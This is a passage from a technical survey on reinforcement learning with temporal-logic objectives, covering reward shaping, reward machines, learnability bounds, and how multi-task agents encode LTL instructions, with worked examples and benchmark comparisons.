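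Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking the bonus back when the progress is lost. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every product state $s$. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this doesn't change which policies are optimal. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first:

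$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Shaping can still change how quickly the learner finds a good policy.

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential automatically for reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards. Their algorithm calculates how much reward an agent could collect from each state if it could choose the machine's transitions freely, then uses the negative of that value as the potential.

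In their example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The potential is −0.9 at the start, −1 once the robot has the coffee, and 0 after success or failure.

| What happens | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| No progress, without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| The robot gets the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| No progress, with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
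| The robot delivers the coffee | 1 | 1 |
| It steps on a decoration, without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| It steps on a decoration, with coffee | 0 | 1 |

Shaping adds exactly 0.9 to the robot's total reward in each of three cases, so it does not encourage the wrong behaviour, even though stepping on a decoration immediately earns 0.9 and getting the coffee earns nothing. A robot that never makes any progress also earns a total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and one that gets the coffee in the first step and delivers it in the second earns 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. Without shaping, the three totals would be 0, 0 and 0.9.

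Camacho and colleagues tested this in three environments with 30 runs each. They combined shaping with a Q-learning method that updates the estimates for every state of the reward machine after each step. Shaping significantly improved performance in the two grid worlds, where the learner used tables, but didn't help in the third environment, which was continuous and required neural networks instead. A guarantee about optimal policies is therefore of little use for predicting learning speed.

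Their tasks rewarded the agent only on completion, whereas omega-regular tasks may go on forever. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) addresses such tasks by shaping the reward according to the cycles in a Büchi automaton, and reports success in continuous environments. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, instead derive a potential from an LDBA by treating it as a random process and calculating the expected reward from each state. They optimistically assume at first that the agent can move the automaton to any neighbouring state in a single step, then update the transition probabilities as the agent gathers experience.

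One example is a farming robot that must repeatedly visit a first field and later a third one, while never entering the second. The LDBA has a starting state, a state for having visited the first field, an accepting state and a trap. If every possible next state is equally likely, then from each of the first two states the automaton stays, advances or falls into the trap with probability 1/3 each, so it eventually advances with probability 1/2. If the accepting state has value $v$, the state before it has value $v/2$ and the starting state $v/4$. The learner therefore receives a positive signal when it reaches the first field, long before it completes a round.

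The shaping signal depends on which equivalent automaton the designer uses. For example, the one-state automaton for GF g has the same potential at all times, so shaping gives the learner no information about its progress. An automaton with more states can mark intermediate steps, which is another reason a larger automaton may be easier to learn from.

Bagatella and colleagues combine their potential with eventual discounting, which discounts only after accepting states. With this discounting, they prove only that an optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original one if the policy's accumulated discount goes to zero, which requires visiting accepting states infinitely often. A failing run may stop being discounted, so its last potential stays in the total.

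In another example with GF g, the automaton has one waiting state and one accepting state. If both are always equally likely to come next, both have potential $1/(1-\gamma)$. A run that succeeds earns a task reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but its shaping rewards add up to $-1/(1-\gamma)$, so its total is 0. A run that waits forever earns no task reward and its potential never changes, so its total is also 0, and the shaped reward no longer distinguishes success from failure. Discounting the waiting steps too, even very slightly, removes the tie because the discounted final potential then goes to 0 in every run.

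## Visiting the petrol station exactly once, and what can be learned in the limit

Most of the faithful reward schemes described so far need a parameter, such as ζ, to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le et al., 2024) gives a translation into average reward that has no such parameter, but its reward function needs its own memory and must take the environment's states and actions as input, not just its labels.

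### Counting to one

Their first example is a car that is either on the road or at a petrol station. On the road it can *stay* or *drive* to the station, and from the station it always returns to the road. Every move works with certainty. The task is to visit the station exactly once, which in LTL is

(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p),

where p marks the drive to the station.

Suppose the designer assigns rewards directly to these moves, with a reward of $r$ for staying on the road. A car that visits the station exactly once stays on the road forever afterwards, so its average reward is $r$, the same as that of a car that never visits. So any reward that makes visiting exactly once optimal also makes never visiting optimal.

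Discounted reward also fails. Some positional policy is always optimal under it, but the car has only two positional policies, always staying and always driving, and both fail the task. This is true even if the designer knows the environment perfectly.

A reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards, supplies the missing memory. It uses its current state and the latest transition in the environment (the state, the action and the next state) to determine its own next state and the reward. The learner works on the product of the environment and the machine, so it sees the current state of each.

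Three machine states are enough for the petrol station: no visits, one visit, and more than one visit. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step in the one-visit state and 0 at every other step.

| Policy | Average reward without the machine | Average reward with the machine | Satisfies the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visit | $r$ | 0 | no |
| Visit once, after any delay | $r$ | 1 | yes |
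| Visit twice, then stay on the road | $r$ | 0 | no |
| Drive back and forth forever | mean of the rewards for the two trips | 0 | no |

This machine is a deterministic automaton for the property with a reward attached to its accepting state. That works here because the car can never return to the accepting state after leaving it. For Rabin automata in general, adding such a reward is not enough.

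### From a Rabin automaton to a reward machine

The general translation starts from a deterministic Rabin automaton (DRA). The simpler version of the translation assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible in the environment but not their probabilities. This is enough to construct the graph of the product MDP and find its accepting end components.

Le and colleagues show that it does not work to give a reward of 1 at every step that the product spends in an accepting end component. Their example amounts to a hall and a room. In the hall, a robot can wait or enter the room, and from the room it returns to the hall. The task is to visit the room infinitely often. The hall and the room, with all their actions, form an accepting end component. A robot that waits in the hall forever stays in this component, so it earns the maximum reward without ever visiting the room.

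The solution is to reward only accepting end components that are simple, meaning that they contain exactly one action for each state. A robot that stays in such a component visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, so the run is accepting. In the example, the simple component consists of going from the hall into the room and back.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find one, the designer takes a state with several actions and deletes all but one, keeping an action that can lead to a good state without passing through the same state again. The designer then deletes any states the robot can no longer reach, and repeats the process until every state has one action.

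The translation then has four steps:

1. The designer lists enough accepting simple components to cover every state that belongs to one.
2. If a state belongs to several components on the list, the one with the lowest number determines the prescribed action.
3. During a run, the machine tracks the DRA's state and gives a reward of 1 at every step that starts in a listed state.
4. If the robot deviates from the prescribed action in a listed state, the machine moves to a sink and gives no further rewards.

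The components may overlap, so the prescribed actions can lead from one component into another, but only into a lower-numbered one. The robot therefore eventually stays in one component.

Each run therefore has an average reward of either 0 or 1, and with probability 1 it gets 1 only if it is accepting. Let $R(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $P(\pi)$ its satisfaction probability. Then

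$$R(\pi) \le P(\pi).$$

Now change $\pi$ so that it follows the prescribed actions as soon as it reaches a listed state, and call the new policy $\pi'$. With probability 1, every accepting run of $\pi$ reaches a listed state, so $R(\pi') \ge P(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ maximizes the average reward, it follows that

$$P(\pi^*) \ge R(\pi^*) \ge R(\pi') \ge P(\pi)$$

for every policy $\pi$. The reward is therefore faithful, whatever the transition probabilities are. The same inequalities show that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

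The machine needs only one more state than the DRA, but it doesn't rank all policies correctly. A robot that waits in the hall once and then visits the room at every opportunity satisfies the task with certainty, yet its average reward is 0.

### Why the impossibility results still hold

No memoryless reward works in every environment for the one-state Rabin automaton for FG a ∨ FG b, but the translation above works once the designer adapts it to marks on transitions. In the two rooms with level floors, the list contains "stay in A" and "stay in B". A robot that stays in its starting room earns an average of 1, while one that keeps tossing a coin soon deviates and earns 0. The theorem against Rabin automata doesn't apply because the sink gives the reward function a bit of memory that the automaton lacks, and because the rewards depend on the room and the action instead of only the letter.

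The second difference also explains why the translation is compatible with a negative result by Alur, Bansal and colleagues. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that no abstract reward machine (one whose only input is the labels) makes average reward faithful to GF b in every environment.

If no b ever arrives, a finite machine eventually repeats a loop of states, with some average reward $x$. If only b's arrive, it also ends up in a loop, and the average there must be higher than $x$, because otherwise a learner could prefer never seeing b. Suppose the robot can choose a route on which b arrives rarely but forever. The rarer the b's, the closer the average gets to $x$. If they are rare enough, the route earns less than a gamble that has a probability just below 1 of producing b at every step and otherwise fails, even though the route always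 succeeds.

If each b earns a reward of 1, for example, a safe route with one b every hundred steps averages only 0.01 per step. The machine of Le and colleagues recognizes the route's states and gives a reward of 1 at every step, including the 99 without a b, so the route averages 1. No single machine can do this for every environment, but the translation builds a new machine for each set of states and actions. Alur and colleagues had posed the open problem of whether such a translation exists.

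Even when all the states are known, no reward machine with a fixed discount factor is faithful for all transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove this for a task as simple as reaching a goal. Discounting can make a quick gamble worth more than a slow route that always succeeds, as with the long safe loop in riskReward. Their proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so more memory doesn't help.

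### When the possible transitions are unknown

A learner usually doesn't know which transitions are possible. Le and colleagues show why this matters with another example, in which a robot must visit the room behind a door infinitely often. Waiting at the door achieves this if the door occasionally opens, but always fails if it never does. The robot can instead take an action that satisfies the task with probability close to 1 and otherwise fails.

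If the door never opens, the gamble is the better choice, so it must earn a higher average reward than waiting. If the door opens very rarely, waiting is the better choice because it succeeds with certainty, but its average reward barely changes, so the gamble still earns more. Therefore, no fixed reward on the environment's own transitions can be right in both cases.

The full version of the translation solves this by recording every product transition that has occurred so far. At each step, the machine uses this graph to determine the simple components and the prescribed actions. Once the robot has seen the door open and returned from the room, waiting at the door becomes part of a simple component. From then on, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step, however long it has to wait.

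The machine can give the wrong rewards at first. In the two rooms with the sloping floor, a robot that starts by staying in B begins to earn rewards, because *stay* has so far always kept it there. After the first slip, the machine records that *stay* can also lead to A, and it stops rewarding the robot for staying in B. There are only finitely many transitions to discover, so these errors affect only finitely many steps and don't change the long-run average. This version uses a flag that switches the rewards off after a deviation and on again when a new transition is discovered. A permanent sink could penalize the robot forever for ignoring a prescription based on an incomplete graph.

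The drawback is that the machine needs a state for every possible set of recorded transitions, so its number of states grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. The car has two locations and two actions, and its automaton has three states. A designer who knows nothing about which moves are possible has to allow for 24 product transitions, and therefore for $2^{24}$ sets, or about 16.8 million. Most of these sets can never occur, but the numbers grow quickly in larger environments.

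### Why no sample size is enough for every environment

Even with a faithful reward, we still need to know how long to train the learner. For discounted reward, some algorithms are probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and a formula gives a number of samples after which the policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number is enough for every environment with a given number of states and actions.

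Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula has a guarantee of this kind only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. The formula a ∧ X a meets this condition because it depends only on the first two letters. "Eventually a", "always a", the settling property and the petrol station task don't meet it.

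Rare transitions are the reason. Suppose a robot has two actions, and each leaves it where it is with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, one of them leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. The robot doesn't know which is which. The right action, repeated forever, reaches the goal with certainty, while the wrong one never does. In $N$ steps, the robot sees a transition out of its starting state with probability

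$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With a million steps and $p = 10^{-9}$, this probability is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, the robot has learned nothing about the difference between the actions. For any sample size the designer fixes in advance, a small enough $p$ makes the sample useless.

A deadline would remove the difficulty. If the robot had only 100 steps to reach the goal, the right action would have about a one in ten million chance of succeeding, so choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. Discounting has a similar effect because it gives distant events almost no weight.

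Alur and colleagues use rare transitions to rule out a slightly different guarantee for safety tasks, one that lets the learner output up to $N$ bad policies at any time during training. They take two environments that differ only in rare transitions and share no near-optimal policy. During the first $2N+1$ steps, the learner probably sees the same thing in both, so it outputs the same policies. Each of these $2N+1$ policies is bad in at least one environment, so in one of them the learner outputs more than $N$ bad policies.

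No choice of automaton avoids these results, because the learner lacks information about the environment. The proof by Yang and colleagues even covers learners that can sample a transition from any state they choose.

### Reaching an optimal policy without knowing when

A learner can still converge to an optimal policy. Standard average-reward algorithms don't guarantee this with reward machines, because most of them assume that the learner can get from any product state to any other. That assumption fails here, since a car that has visited the petrol station twice can never return to the state for one visit.

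Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems with a PAC algorithm. Round $k$ uses the discount factor $1-1/k$, an error of $1/k$ and a failure probability of $1/k^2$. The discounted reward of a positional policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, approaches its average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Since there are only finitely many deterministic positional policies, from some round on, no policy with a lower average reward can pass as nearly optimal. The expected number of failed rounds is at most

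$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64,$$

so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. After some round, every policy the algorithm outputs is optimal. This settled another open problem from Alur and colleagues, who had asked whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL tasks. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that round, and the paper reports no experiments.

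Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar guarantee for tasks of reaching a set of target states, without rewards. PAC algorithms exist for such tasks if the learner knows a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability, $p_{\min}$. Their algorithm guesses this bound. In stage $k$, it assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $2^{-k}$ and also uses $2^{-k}$ as the permitted error and the failure probability.

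The guess at $p_{\min}$ matters when a simulation seems to be stuck in a loop, because the loop might have a rare exit. If every exit has a probability of at least $1/1{,}024$, for example, the learner needs to try an action about 7,070 times to be 99.9% sure that the action has no exit. In early stages the guess may be too high, so the learner may miss exits. Eventually the guess falls below $p_{\min}$, and the permitted error falls below the gap between the best deterministic positional policies and the next best. From then on, every stage that doesn't fail returns an optimal policy, and with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

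The theorem by Le and colleagues already guarantees optimal policies from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing convergence in value only. The newer result adds an explanation of when this happens, in terms of $p_{\min}$ and the gap between policies. With 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, its worst-case bound on the gap is about $10^{-58}$, and the permitted error doesn't become that small until stage 193. In practice, learning was much faster. On nine benchmarks with ten trials each, the policies' success probability settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, the dining philosophers, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on that probability started to converge only around stage 16, so it found a good policy long before it could verify that the policy was good.

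They also write that any such algorithm for reachability immediately gives one for all omega-regular properties. But this needs a further step, because one standard reduction to reachability requires the graph of the product, and the one that adds a sink requires a sufficiently large ζ. The learner is given neither. Further rounds of guessing might supply them, but the paper's algorithm and experiments cover only reachability.

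### Bounds that need one extra number

To know when to stop training, users have to supply some information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time. For a fixed positional policy, this is the smallest number of steps $T$ within which the run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of one of its possible final components twice. For an MDP, $T$ is the maximum over all positional policies.

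After $T$ steps, the learner can usually tell how a run would continue forever. It could then estimate a fixed policy's satisfaction probability by simulating runs of length $T$ and counting the successful ones. With ε = δ = 0.05, 738 runs are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The algorithm builds a model of the product and marks an action in a state as known once it has been sampled often enough. Until then, the action leads to certain success in the model, which makes the learner more likely to try it. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy in this optimistic model and follows it for $T$ steps, stopping when the policy is unlikely to take an unknown action. The final policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples is polynomial in $T$, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

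This method works with any good-for-MDPs automaton that has a Büchi, parity or Rabin condition. It can handle Rabin automata because it computes its policies from the estimated model and doesn't have to turn the acceptance condition into rewards.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, ask how much the learner loses during training. Let $v^*$ be the best satisfaction probability and $v_k$ that of the policy in episode $k$. The regret after $K$ episodes is

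$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^* - v_k).$$

An algorithm is regret-free if $R(K)/K$ approaches 0. Their algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, at a confidence level the user chooses. The user must also supply a lower bound on $p_{\min}$.

The algorithm first uses this bound to learn which transitions are possible. It then forms the product with a DRA and sorts the end components into targets and traps, which leaves only a reachability task. In each episode, it uses the data so far to compute a range for every transition probability, and follows the policy that would be best if the true values were as favourable as these ranges allow. If the robot enters a trap, it restarts from the initial state. The episode ends when the robot reaches a target or a deadline passes. Without the deadline, a policy that never reaches a target could use up the entire training time.

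The paper's test for targets is too strict for Rabin conditions. It accepts a maximal end component only if it contains a good state and no bad state of any pair. In the two-room example, the maximal end component contains both rooms, so it includes bad states for the settling property. The algorithm would find no target, although staying in A is certain to succeed. A designer can fix this by taking each pair in turn, removing its bad states, and looking in the remaining graph for end components that contain one of its good states. This needs only the graph, which the algorithm has already learned.

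A regret bound helps the user decide when to stop, because they can wait until the average loss per episode is small enough. But the bound allows the learner to keep making mistakes forever. A learner that uses a failing policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a regret of at most $\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes, yet it never settles on good policies. The algorithms that converge in the limit rule this out, but the user can't tell from them when to stop.

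### Average reward in a single run

All these methods restart the environment many times. Kazemi and colleagues instead learn from a single uninterrupted run. They can do this because they consider only communicating environments and absolute liveness properties. The settling property is an absolute liveness property, since no finite beginning can prevent a run from satisfying it. A run that has visited the petrol station twice has already failed the petrol station task, so their method doesn't cover that task.

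Even if the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton may not be. In the LDBA for the settling property, a learner that has jumped to *only a* can never reach *only b*. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its starting state. This action carries a penalty, while accepting transitions earn a reward of 1. Returning to the start is safe for an absolute liveness property, because a run that satisfies the property still satisfies it when the robot's earlier steps are added as a finite beginning.

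The penalty must be large enough that repeated resets aren't worthwhile, and the size needed again depends on the environment. If some positional policy keeps resetting the automaton, but only once every 100 steps on average, the proof requires a penalty of more than 100. In the experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough for most environments, but the one called adverse needed 150.

They compared this method with the sink reward and with Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors, both combined with Q-learning. For each method and environment, they tried 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps without restarting the environment. In many of the environments, no combination worked for the older methods, while in every environment some combinations gave the new method a success probability of 1. When they allowed the older methods to restart the environment, the new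 method was faster in some environments and slower in others. On a small frozen lake, it took 1 second, compared with 20 for the sink reward and 10 for the two discount factors. On a larger grid, it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3.

### What an extra automaton state can cost

The methods differ in the automaton they use and in what the user must know about the environment beyond its states and actions.

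| Method | Automaton | What the user must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with a sequence of discounted problems | DRA | nothing more | only optimal policies after some unknown round |
| Guessing $p_{\min}$ in stages | none, for reachability tasks | nothing more | only optimal policies after some unknown stage |
| PAC learning with an optimistic model | good-for-MDPs, with a Büchi, parity or Rabin condition | the recurrence time, or a bound on it | a nearly optimal policy after a known number of samples |
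| Regret-free learning | DRA | a lower bound on $p_{\min}$ | a known bound on the average loss per episode |
| Average reward without restarts | good-for-MDPs Büchi | that the environment is communicating, and a large enough penalty | convergence to an optimal policy, for absolute liveness properties |

Equivalent automata can lead to very different bounds, because the number of states in these results is that of the product. If the user knows only $p_{\min}$, Perez and colleagues bound the recurrence time by

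$$T \le 2n\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1-p_{\min}^{\,n}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of product states. With 10 states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and ε = 0.1, this is about $6 \times 10^{11}$ steps. An equivalent automaton that doubles the number of product states raises the bound to about $10^{22}$, even though the environment and the task are the same.

A larger automaton may hardly change the true recurrence time. For example, a robot that sees g forever has visited every product state twice after two time steps with the one-state automaton for GF g, and after four with the two-state automaton. A larger automaton is therefore much less of a disadvantage for a user who can estimate the recurrence time directly than for one who has to derive it from $p_{\min}$.

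## Agents that read the automaton as an instruction

All the learners described so far train on one task and must retrain from scratch for each new one. In multi-task learning, a single policy is trained on many formulas and must then follow new ones without further training. The policy is a neural network that takes the environment's state and an encoding of the task as input. Training aims to maximize the average satisfaction probability over the formulas the policy might receive.

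The formula or automaton still determines the rewards during training, but the network now also receives it as input. For a single task, the automaton's states can be numbered arbitrarily, because the learner finds out what to do in each one. But state 5 of a new automaton is unrelated to state 5 of an old one. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a fixed-size encoding that represents tasks similarly when they require similar behaviour.

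### One task, two inputs

*LTL2Action* (2021) uses the formula itself as the input and rewrites it after every step to describe what remains to be done. This procedure, called progression, replaces each label with true or false, depending on the current letter, and replaces F φ with "φ after this letter, or F φ".

Take the task "visit a, then b", or F(a ∧ F b). After a letter with a but no b, the rules produce

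F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b).

The second half is redundant, because every word that satisfies it also satisfies F b. The result is equivalent to F b, but its syntax tree has eight nodes instead of two. LTL2Action gives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, which happens at the next b in both cases. Every run earns the same reward under both versions, but the network receives different inputs and may choose different actions. Training can correct this only for versions that appear often enough.

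Simplifying the formula helps, but common methods miss some equivalences. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out that progressed formulas correspond to automaton states up to propositional equivalence, which treats each temporal part as a variable with no inner structure. The two versions above then become "x" and "x or y", so they still count as different.

LTL2Action uses a graph neural network to encode the formula's syntax tree as a vector, passing information along the tree's edges. The network trains together with the policy, on a new random formula in each episode. The reward restricts the method to tasks that a run can complete in finite time, which excludes the settling property.

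### Paths to acceptance

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, instead translate the formula into an LDBA and give the network a path through it. Their method has four steps:

1. A search lists every path from the automaton's current state to an accepting state and around a loop that returns to it.
2. Each step of a path becomes two sets of letters. The letters to reach move the automaton along the path, and the letters to avoid move it to some other state.
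3. The network encodes each set by adding up learned vectors for its letters, so their order doesn't matter. A recurrent network then combines the steps into one vector. For endless loops, it reads only the part up to a fixed number of accepting visits.
4. A second network estimates the value of each path. The agent follows the best one until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

Training uses random sequences of such steps instead of formulas. Completing a sequence earns a reward of 1, and reading a letter the agent must avoid ends the episode with −1. The sequences become harder as the agent improves, but on a seven-by-seven grid of letters they never exceed three steps. Jackermeier and Abate discount every time step because they prefer faster policies, even if these succeed slightly less often.

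The DeepLTL paper reports tests on 16 complex formulas in three environments, with five training runs per method. DeepLTL succeeded in 96% of episodes on average, compared with 61% for LTL2Action and 80% for GCRL-LTL, which learns to reach single labels and plans a route through a Büchi automaton. DeepLTL also succeeded in 98% of episodes on sequences of 12 goals, four times as long as any it saw in training.

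However, the methods in this comparison differ in more than their representation. LTL2Action trained on random formulas without gradually increasing difficulty, and GCRL-LTL uses a different planner and, in one environment, larger networks. A cleaner test kept the sequences and the rest of the architecture but replaced the recurrent network with a small Transformer. Average success on six formulas fell from 93% to 77%, so the choice of network for processing the sequences can affect performance even when the sequences stay the same.

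Jackermeier and Abate also compared DeepLTL with RAD embeddings, which encode a whole deterministic automaton at once. The two had similar success rates on tasks whose automata have four to eight states. On two tasks with 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL succeeded 92% and 94% of the time, and RAD embeddings about 65%. These larger automata come from different, more complicated formulas, so the result doesn't show what happens when the same task is given a larger automaton. The two methods also differ in how they are trained and how they choose a path.

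### How an equivalent automaton could mislead DeepLTL

DeepLTL's trained network can make different choices when given equivalent automata. Suppose the task is GF g ∨ GF h, and the LDBA has a separate branch for each half. The robot can reach g every five steps with certainty. Reaching h takes eight steps, with a 10% risk of getting stuck. The discount factor is 0.94, as in the letter grid, and each path ends at its first accepting visit.

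| Path | Requirement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g branch that accepts after every g | one g | $0.94^5 = 0.73$ |
| g branch that accepts after every second g | two g's | $0.94^{10} = 0.54$ |
| h branch | one h | $0.9 \cdot 0.94^8 = 0.55$ |

With the first version of the g branch, a network that correctly estimates these values chooses g and always succeeds, but with the second it chooses h and fails 10% of the time. Its weights and the rewards it trained on are the same in both cases.

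Redundant states can cause a different problem. If reading c only moves the automaton between two copies of the same state, c becomes a letter to avoid on any path that stays in one copy. The robot might then take a detour around a harmless region. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every such letter was too restrictive, so at test time they avoid only those that reduce the estimated value by at least a threshold (0.4 in their experiments). This should remove c from the letters to avoid if the network gives both copies similar values.

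The automaton also affects the scores for tasks that never end. Jackermeier and Abate count visits to accepting states and report 17.8 per episode for DeepLTL and 6.7 for GCRL-LTL on one task. An automaton that reaches an accepting state only every second round would halve the count even if the agent behaved the same way, so the scores are comparable only if they come from the same automaton.

### One subgoal at a time

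A simpler approach gives the network only the next step. GenZ-LTL, for example, gives it the letters it must currently reach and avoid, and trains it on single subgoals. Many formulas then produce the same inputs, so the network can follow new formulas more easily, but it has no information about what comes later.

*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) uses two one-way conveyor belts to show how agents can fail when they consider only the next goal. The agent must pass several goals in order. All but the last lie on both belts, and the last is in a room at the end of only one of them. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, because their policies choose a belt based only on the first goal. Methods that encode the whole task generally kept high success rates, even with 32 goals.

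The policy here lacks information about the future, whereas the robot in the corridor lacked a record of the past. In both cases, the policy receives the same input in situations that require different actions.

GenZ-LTL can also simplify the robot's observations. A handwritten function replaces the coloured zones around the robot with generic features for "reach" and "avoid", so a new colour looks the same as a familiar one. In an ablation with a simulated robot arm that changed only the network's input, success was 100% with this function and 45% without it. But the function requires observations that separate neatly by label, so it doesn't work in every environment.

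### States labelled with formulas

In SemLTL, Abate and colleagues use a translation that labels every LDBA state with the formulas it stands for. The main formula describes what remains of the task, as in LTL2Action. A second formula tracks the current round of a recurring goal. For GF r, this second formula is F r, which becomes true when r occurs and then resets. SemLTL builds automaton states only when the agent reaches them or could jump to them.

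Abate and colleagues give the network numbers computed from the formulas rather than the formulas themselves. One such number is *trueness*, the proportion of true/false assignments that make the formula true when each temporal part is treated as a variable. For example, F r ∧ FG y becomes "x and y", so its trueness is 1/4, while FG y alone has 1/2. For each letter, the network receives the change in trueness that the letter would cause.

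Trueness depends on how the formula is written. In the earlier example, F(a ∧ F b) has trueness 1/2. After an a, the remaining formula can be written as F b, which also has trueness 1/2, or as F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b), which has 3/4. Simplifying to the short form reduces the change in trueness from +1/4 to 0, so it no longer shows that reading a was progress. Abate and colleagues use the short form in an example of this kind, although the progression rules in their appendix produce the long one. They also note that F r ∧ G ¬r has trueness 1/4, although no word satisfies it.

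A second group of numbers, called *propositional attention*, measures how much the task depends on one label once another has occurred. In an experiment with conveyor belts, the agent must fetch a parcel and then a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task, and each tool is at the end of a different belt. The agent learns the optimal policy with propositional attention but succeeds half the time without it, because the two tasks then look the same at the start. The automata and rewards are the same in both versions, so this is the clearest evidence that the encoding alone can determine whether the agent succeeds.

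For the main experiments, Abate and colleagues trained SemLTL on increasingly difficult formulas, with at most three steps in a row on the letter grid and two in an environment with coloured zones. They also tested it on much larger formulas. The table gives success rates on tasks that end.

| Environment and task family | Average LDBA states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
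| Letters, small tasks | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Letters, alternative routes with different things to avoid | 233 | 57% | no action in time | 99% |
| Letters, alternative routes with one thing to avoid | 1,072 | 12% | no action in time | 91% |
| Zones, small tasks | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| Zones, alternative routes with different things to avoid | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% |
| Zones, reactions to triggers | 107 | 74% | no action in time | 98% |

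DeepLTL often failed to choose its first action within 600 seconds because it has to list every path. For an automaton with $n$ states, the number of paths can approach $e \cdot n!$, or about a million for nine states and $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ for 18. The number of states alone doesn't predict these timeouts. DeepLTL handled the zone tasks with 83 states but ran out of time on a family that averaged 28. For the tasks with 1,072 states, SemLTL built about seven states per episode.

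On tasks that end, SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same formula but encode it differently, so the gap between their results is good evidence for the effect of the encoding. The comparison isn't a perfect ablation, because the training tasks also differed. On the letter grid, only SemLTL trained on gradually harder tasks. In the zone environment, both did, but SemLTL also trained on tasks that never end.

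### Comparing the methods in one program

*Jaxolotl* reimplements six methods with the same learning algorithm, PPO, and shares components such as the network that reads the observations. It adds StructLTL, which is similar to DeepLTL but describes each step with Boolean formulas instead of sets of letters. Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten policies per method and ran 512 episodes for each policy and formula. These are the success rates on tasks that end:

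| Method | Task input | Letters | Zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | syntax tree | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | next label | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | next reach-avoid step | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | next reach-avoid step | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| DeepLTL | reach-avoid sequence | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
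| SemLTL | numbers computed from state labels | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | sequence of Boolean formulas | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |

SemLTL again does much better than LTL2Action, but here it falls behind DeepLTL on letters and zones. The difference between StructLTL and DeepLTL on the robot arm suggests that how a step is written can matter a great deal. But a different input also needs a different encoder, and the training curricula still vary between methods.

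Giving the network the whole task doesn't guarantee that it uses this information. In another version of the zone environment, entering a purple zone removes all the green ones, so the agent has to avoid purple zones if it will need a green one later. StructLTL reached 93% and DeepLTL 84%, but SemLTL reached only 67.5%, slightly below GenZ-LTL's 70%.

### Learning progress without seeing the automaton

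*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) removes the automaton from the network's input. One network, the predictor, reads the episode so far and estimates the probability that the run will eventually satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, receives the current environment state and the predictor's last hidden layer, which stands in for the automaton's state. The two networks take turns training, the predictor on completed runs with yes-or-no labels and the actor on the total reward of each run.

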